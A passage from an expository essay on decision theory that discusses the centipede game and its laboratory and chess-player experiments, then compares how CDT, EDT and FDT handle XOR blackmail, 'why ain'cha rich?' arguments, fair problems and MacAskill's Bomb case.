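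Brandenburger discusses a more charitable explanation of Ann's move in the game with equal payoffs. She gave up a certain 2 by continuing, so Bob might infer that she is aiming for 3 and continue too. To infer this, he has to consider that she might expect him to continue. If he is sure she expects him to stop, continuing was a mistake whatever she plans to do next, and he can't use her rationality to predict her second move. Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi had earlier proved that play follows the backward induction path if the model includes every belief a player might have, so that Bob can find a sensible explanation whenever one exists.

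In the centipede game, charity leads Bob to take the money at move 2. If Ann is rational and thinks he is too, the best explanation for her pass is that she hopes he will pass and intends to take at move 3. He has reason to pass only if he thinks she might follow some other rule, as Binmore suggested. The dispute is partly about whether a surprising act should change Bob's opinion of Ann's beliefs or of her decision rule.

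### What students did

McKelvey and Palfrey had students play the game against anonymous opponents, never the same one twice. Some played the four-move game above, some played it for four times the money, and others played a six-move version. The first player took at once in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games nobody took. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study and found that play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original.

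McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that the students thought a few of their opponents might be altruists. This can make a selfish player pass too, because she benefits from being mistaken for one. A simple version of their idea shows how few altruists it takes. Suppose everyone knows that a share q of players, below 1/7, always pass, and that the rest maximise their own money:

1. At move 4, only an altruistic Bob passes. At move 3, a selfish Ann is willing to pass if the chance that Bob is an altruist is at least 1/7.
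2. If selfish Bobs never passed at move 2, Ann would conclude that any Bob who passed was an altruist, and she would pass at move 3. Selfish Bobs would then want to pass. If they always passed, she would learn nothing and take, so they would not want to. In equilibrium they pass just often enough for one in seven of the Bobs who pass to be an altruist. In total, a share 7q of Bobs pass.
3. At move 1, passing is better for a selfish Ann if Bob will pass with a probability above 1/7. This is true when 7q is above 1/7, so q has to be above 1/49, or about 2%.

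If 5% of players are altruists, 35% of Bobs pass at move 2. Passing at move 1 is then worth 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 1.60 = $0.69 to Ann, compared with $0.40 for taking. A maximiser should therefore pass if she knows that 95% of players are maximisers, but take if it is common knowledge that all of them are. If Ann did not know the share of altruists, knowing that she is selfish would lower her estimate of q and make passing less attractive. The same kind of inference encouraged cooperation in the joint project.

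EconPort, an online economics handbook, adds two possible explanations besides altruism. Students may have experimented with different strategies or pressed the wrong key.

### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to reasoning backwards and might expect other chess players to do the same. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play a six-move centipede game. The first player could end the game at once by taking $4 and leaving the other player $1. If nobody ever took, the players would receive $256 and $64. Of the first movers, 69% took at once, including all 26 Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. In a separate laboratory experiment, students took at once about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. The students' own ability to reason backwards was the same in both cases, so they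 probably expected chess players to behave differently.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed the field design closely and got almost the opposite result. They recruited 206 players at two American tournaments and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. Only 3.9% of first movers ended the game on the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. About 45% of games reached at least the fifth move.

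The players also tried a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who leaves the total at 90 can't lose, since the opponent can reach only 91 to 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. In 57% of pairs, someone found this solution at the first opportunity. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first move. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Those who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances to take on the first move, and none did.

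An inability to reason backwards therefore can't explain why these players passed. First movers who passed earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they could have taken. An analyst who scored players by their winnings would recommend passing against these opponents, and a maximiser who correctly predicted the opponents' behaviour would have passed too.

Nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference between the two studies. Levitt and colleagues had each pair play several games together, which might explain it, but players who began with the centipede game ended it on the first move even less often, in 1.9% of cases. They also note that chess players often cooperate at tournaments, for example by agreeing to draw. One Grandmaster said he could trust his opponent because "this man is my friend". But the players in the earlier study were also used to tournament chess.

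Some players in the later study were not maximising their own money. Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, which reduced their payoff from $128 to $64 with no later move to gain from. Their opponents had reason to expect some generosity, so the players did not have the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem assumes. Aumann compared that assumption to the idea of an ideal gas. Frequent passing therefore doesn't refute the theorem. Grandmasters who all take immediately don't confirm it either, since they might do so for other reasons. Their games also end before Bob can respond to a surprising pass, and Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what he would have done.

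## XOR blackmail: which agents should an outside analyst compare?

In the centipede game, an analyst could recommend passing because players who passed won more money. In XOR blackmail, she has two groups of agents to choose from, and they lead to opposite recommendations. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. A forecaster who never lies or makes mistakes finds out whether it is true. He also predicts whether she would pay if she got a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

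- she has termites
- she would pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people normally mean something else by it. The forecaster did not put the termites there and cannot remove them.

Suppose 1% of houses have termites. A payer is someone who would pay if they received the letter, and a refuser is someone who wouldn't.

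| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuser | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The average losses are:

payers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

refusers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An analyst who compares all agents, whether or not they received the letter, recommends refusing, because paying never saves a house. But if she compares only those who received the letter, she finds that every payer lost $1,000 and every refuser lost $1,000,000, so paying seems to save $999,000.

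### What each theory does with the letter

A homeowner who follows EDT considers only the cases in which the letter has arrived. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she chooses to pay.

In the smoking lesion problem, a follower of EDT could escape its bad advice by knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR blackmail. However well she knows herself, a letter followed by a refusal still means she has termites. The exception, as with the two envelopes, is when she is so sure she will refuse that EDT has no other act to consider.

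Before any letter arrives, the same woman would rather be someone who refuses to pay. If she expects that she would otherwise pay, she should be willing to spend up to $990 on a binding promise not to, or on having someone throw away her post.

CDT uses the same probability of termites, q, for both acts. Paying costs $1,000 + $1,000,000q and refusing costs $1,000,000q, so she should refuse. If she knows that she follows CDT, she can infer from the letter that q is 1, but paying still wouldn't help.

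An FDT agent supposes that her decision procedure outputs "pay" in response to the letter. This changes the circumstances in which she would receive the letter, but not whether she has termites. Her expected loss is therefore $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she refuses. An updateless agent makes the same comparison as if she had not yet opened her post.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The follower of CDT thinks that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there and she would be another $1,000 poorer. This counterfactual is inconsistent because it makes an infallible forecaster wrong. The follower of FDT thinks that she would still have had termites but would never have received the letter.

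### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis gave the name "Why ain'cha rich?" to the argument that people who choose rationally should not foreseeably end up poorer than people who don't. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and everyone can work this out in advance. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price concluded that if everyone knows a strategy CDT calls irrational will do better on average, it is rational to play it.

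Lewis replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Suppose 1,000 people of each type play:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 |

Within each column, two-boxers get $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall because most of them found the million in the box. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells bases the reply on this, distinguishing people who do well because of their opportunities from people who do well because of their decisions. A one-boxer can answer that she had the better opportunity because she was going to take one box.

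We can sort the homeowners in the same way. Among those with termites, payers and refusers lose the same amount, but among those without, payers lose $1,000 more. Refusing is therefore better when we compare people with equal opportunities, even though paying seems better among those who receive the letter.

An analyst can thus choose among three comparisons. The table also includes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for an agent who sees the million and a predictor who occasionally errs:

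| Whom the analyst compares | Newcomb, opaque | Newcomb, million visible | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone of each type | One box | One box | Refuse |
| People who have observed the same things | One box | Both boxes | Pay |
| People with the same box contents, or the same termites | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |

From top to bottom, the rows match the advice of FDT, EDT and CDT. Each theory does best on the comparison its followers consider relevant, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument isn't enough on its own to choose between them.

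A defender of EDT who cites the average over everyone in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to ignore the same average for the homeowners in XOR blackmail. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly objects that the wealth of EDT's followers does not vindicate the theory, because their success doesn't generalise. The defender's best answer is that she was always comparing people with the same evidence, which in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem means everyone.

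Wells offers a new "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. It uses a case in which followers of EDT supposedly end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having equal opportunities. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which this is true. He finds four problems the example could represent, and in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.

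It is hard to say what makes opportunities equal without assuming a decision theory. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* illustrates this with a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica thinks that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe calls this unfair because the people had different opportunities. When Erica asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe falls back on the familiar formulations of CDT.

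### When a problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems unfairly punish rational agents, but deny that Newcomb's problem is one of them. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They claim FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate an unfair problem with an agent that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Suppose a predictor gives $1 million to agents that choose this way and nothing to anyone else. Offered "both boxes" or "one box", the alphabetical agent and a follower of CDT each take both boxes, but only the alphabetical agent gets the million. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor treats all one-boxers alike, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents can control what they choose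 but not which decision procedure they implement.

That contrast is less clear for an agent that has read its own code, since the code determines its choice too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem, because it also compares several acts when a deterministic agent can take only one.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out another problem with their definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Payoffs depend only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may win. Intuitively, we should compare its score with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from a copy of itself. They don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

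The condition may also exclude too much. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong imagines rewards that depend on both a program's output (A or B) and its running time (short or long). Two programs with the same output can then earn different amounts. But a program could work out the reward for each of the four combinations, then either answer at once or keep running first. Since such a program could achieve whichever combination had the highest reward, Leong calls the problem fair in a limited sense.

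This works only if the program can do the calculation quickly enough to still count as short. Code for handling other problems and checking its work both slow it down. Leong therefore suggests that fairness can come in degrees, depending on how much extra processing a program can fit in before it has to choose the short option. If the best reward goes to a long program, the time limit doesn't matter.

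Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition of a fair problem will favour FDT. If "depends on behaviour" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't affect. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. He later added that comparing agents' success is relevant only if they face the same choice. If a host gives followers of CDT a five-star menu and offers followers of EDT only rotten rat meat or stale bread, the CDT followers' better dinners are not evidence for CDT.

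### Someone who is already being blackmailed

Schwarz's main objection concerns an agent who is already being blackmailed. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells you not to pay, because people who wouldn't pay seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

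Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case with larger sums. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1 million, unless the victim sends $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she always recognises payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. The average losses are:

payers: $1,000

refusers: e × $1,000,000

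Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, so FDT refuses even after the program has started. At 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100, and FDT pays. Among people the blackmailer has already targeted, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1 million.

A CDT agent refused to pay the forecaster because money can't remove termites, but it pays here because money can stop the program. CDT agents therefore remain attractive targets for real blackmail.

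A commenter told Schwarz that with perfect predictors, the situations in which FDT does badly can't occur. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors that are reliable but fallible. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but prefers to judge theories by their results in many different decision problems, regardless of how agents come to face them. On that test, the rare refuser who gets blackmailed counts as much as the many who don't. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

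Another reply is that you can't be sure you are really being blackmailed. You might be a hypothetical version of yourself whom the blackmailer is considering, and your decision settles whether she makes the threat. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer predicts people by general reasoning. If she runs detailed simulations, you have more reason to doubt that you are the original, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing.

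He also suggests another way to discourage blackmailers. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. The agent's preferences then make refusal rational without any change to CDT.

### The Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, while Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

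According to FDT, you should take Left. Let D be the dollar cost of burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs D × 10⁻²⁴ on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100, so Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. But someone who can see the bomb is choosing between certain death and paying $100, and according to both CDT and EDT, she should pay.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, it should take the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle because it also counts how the agent would have done in situations it now knows are not actual.

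Demski replied that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. He compared the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But this agent can still take Right, while a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed, so the comparison works only if we have already decided to evaluate the policy rather than the act.

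MacAskill also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. As one commenter pointed out, if the simulation saw no bomb, an agent can plan to take Left when Left looks empty and Right when there is a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost never plants a bomb, and if she plants one by mistake, the agent pays $100 and lives. An updateless agent would adopt this plan and agree with MacAskill. They still disagree if the simulation also saw a bomb.

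MacAskill had another objection to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado looks better. Demski answered that, by those probabilities, the best policy is "choose whichever you turn out to like", which now selects hummus. Under his standard, an agent can use what it learns but must still follow the best policy.

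### Scoring acts and scoring policies

MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mix up two questions, which act is right and which decision procedure an agent should have. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, CDT could be the correct standard for acts even if an agent did better by using some other procedure. (The training that moved Kimi towards CDT graded acts one at a time.)

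MacAskill also argues that the best decision procedure depends on the world. In a country that burned FDT's followers at the stake, for example, a parent would not want her child to follow FDT. In practice the best procedure would probably be none of the standard theories, since nobody could do their calculations at every moment. He prefers a "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can recognise such people and choose to deal with them.

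A drawback of this view is that an agent can do the wrong thing because it has the right character. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory whose followers have no reason to wish they followed another. A follower of CDT would pay to be bound in advance to refuse blackmail, while a follower of FDT would refuse without being bound.

The dispute continues. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A critic replied that this wins the argument by definition. The definition matters because someone who evaluates only acts can accept every figure in FDT's favour and still take Right.

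### An evolutionary contest

Evolution seems to offer a neutral test of decision theories, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made FDT compete directly with other theories and concluded that it also performs well in more classical game theory problems, but the main contest left out EDT.

A contest of this kind scores types by how well all their members do, as in the top row of the earlier table. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each start with $2 million and have descendants in proportion to their remaining money. Payers average $1,989,010 and refusers $1,990,000, so refusers very slowly become more common. If only people who received the forecaster's letter have descendants, the parents are 990 payers with $1,999,000 each and 10 refusers with $1,000,000 each, so payers take over almost at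 once.

LessWrong users argued about this choice in the comments on *FDT in an evolutionary environment* (2023), a post by the gears to ascension that shared Topper's paper. One commenter defended EDT by arguing that only two of the four possibilities remain once the letter has arrived, and that paying is plainly the better one. An opponent used all four possibilities to show that payers do worse.

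Another opponent proposed a simpler case. A transparent box holds $1 or $100. If the predictor expects you to take $1 on seeing it, she puts in $1 with probability 99% and otherwise $100. If she expects you to leave the $1, she puts in $100 with probability 99% and otherwise $1. The average winnings are:

always taking the money: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

taking only $100: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

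EDT's defender said that we may compare only agents in exactly the same situation, and that anyone who sees $1 gains by taking it. The reply was that this is like preferring a bet that wins only on a six to one that wins on one through five, because the first bet does better when the die lands on six.

The defender then argued that if we go back to before the agent saw the box, we should also go back to before it knew the rules. At that point it might be about to enter any of countless environments, including some with no predictor and some that punish followers of FDT. FDT would have to do better across all of them, and if it did, a follower of EDT could commit in advance to acting like a follower of FDT. One opponent found it strange to call EDT better if the best its followers could do was turn themselves into followers of FDT.

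Most of the added environments don't affect the comparison, because an agent's policy can depend on the rules of the game. An agent can leave the $1 in this game and take it in any game without a predictor. The environments that do count against FDT are those that penalize agents for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition was supposed to settle whether to include them.
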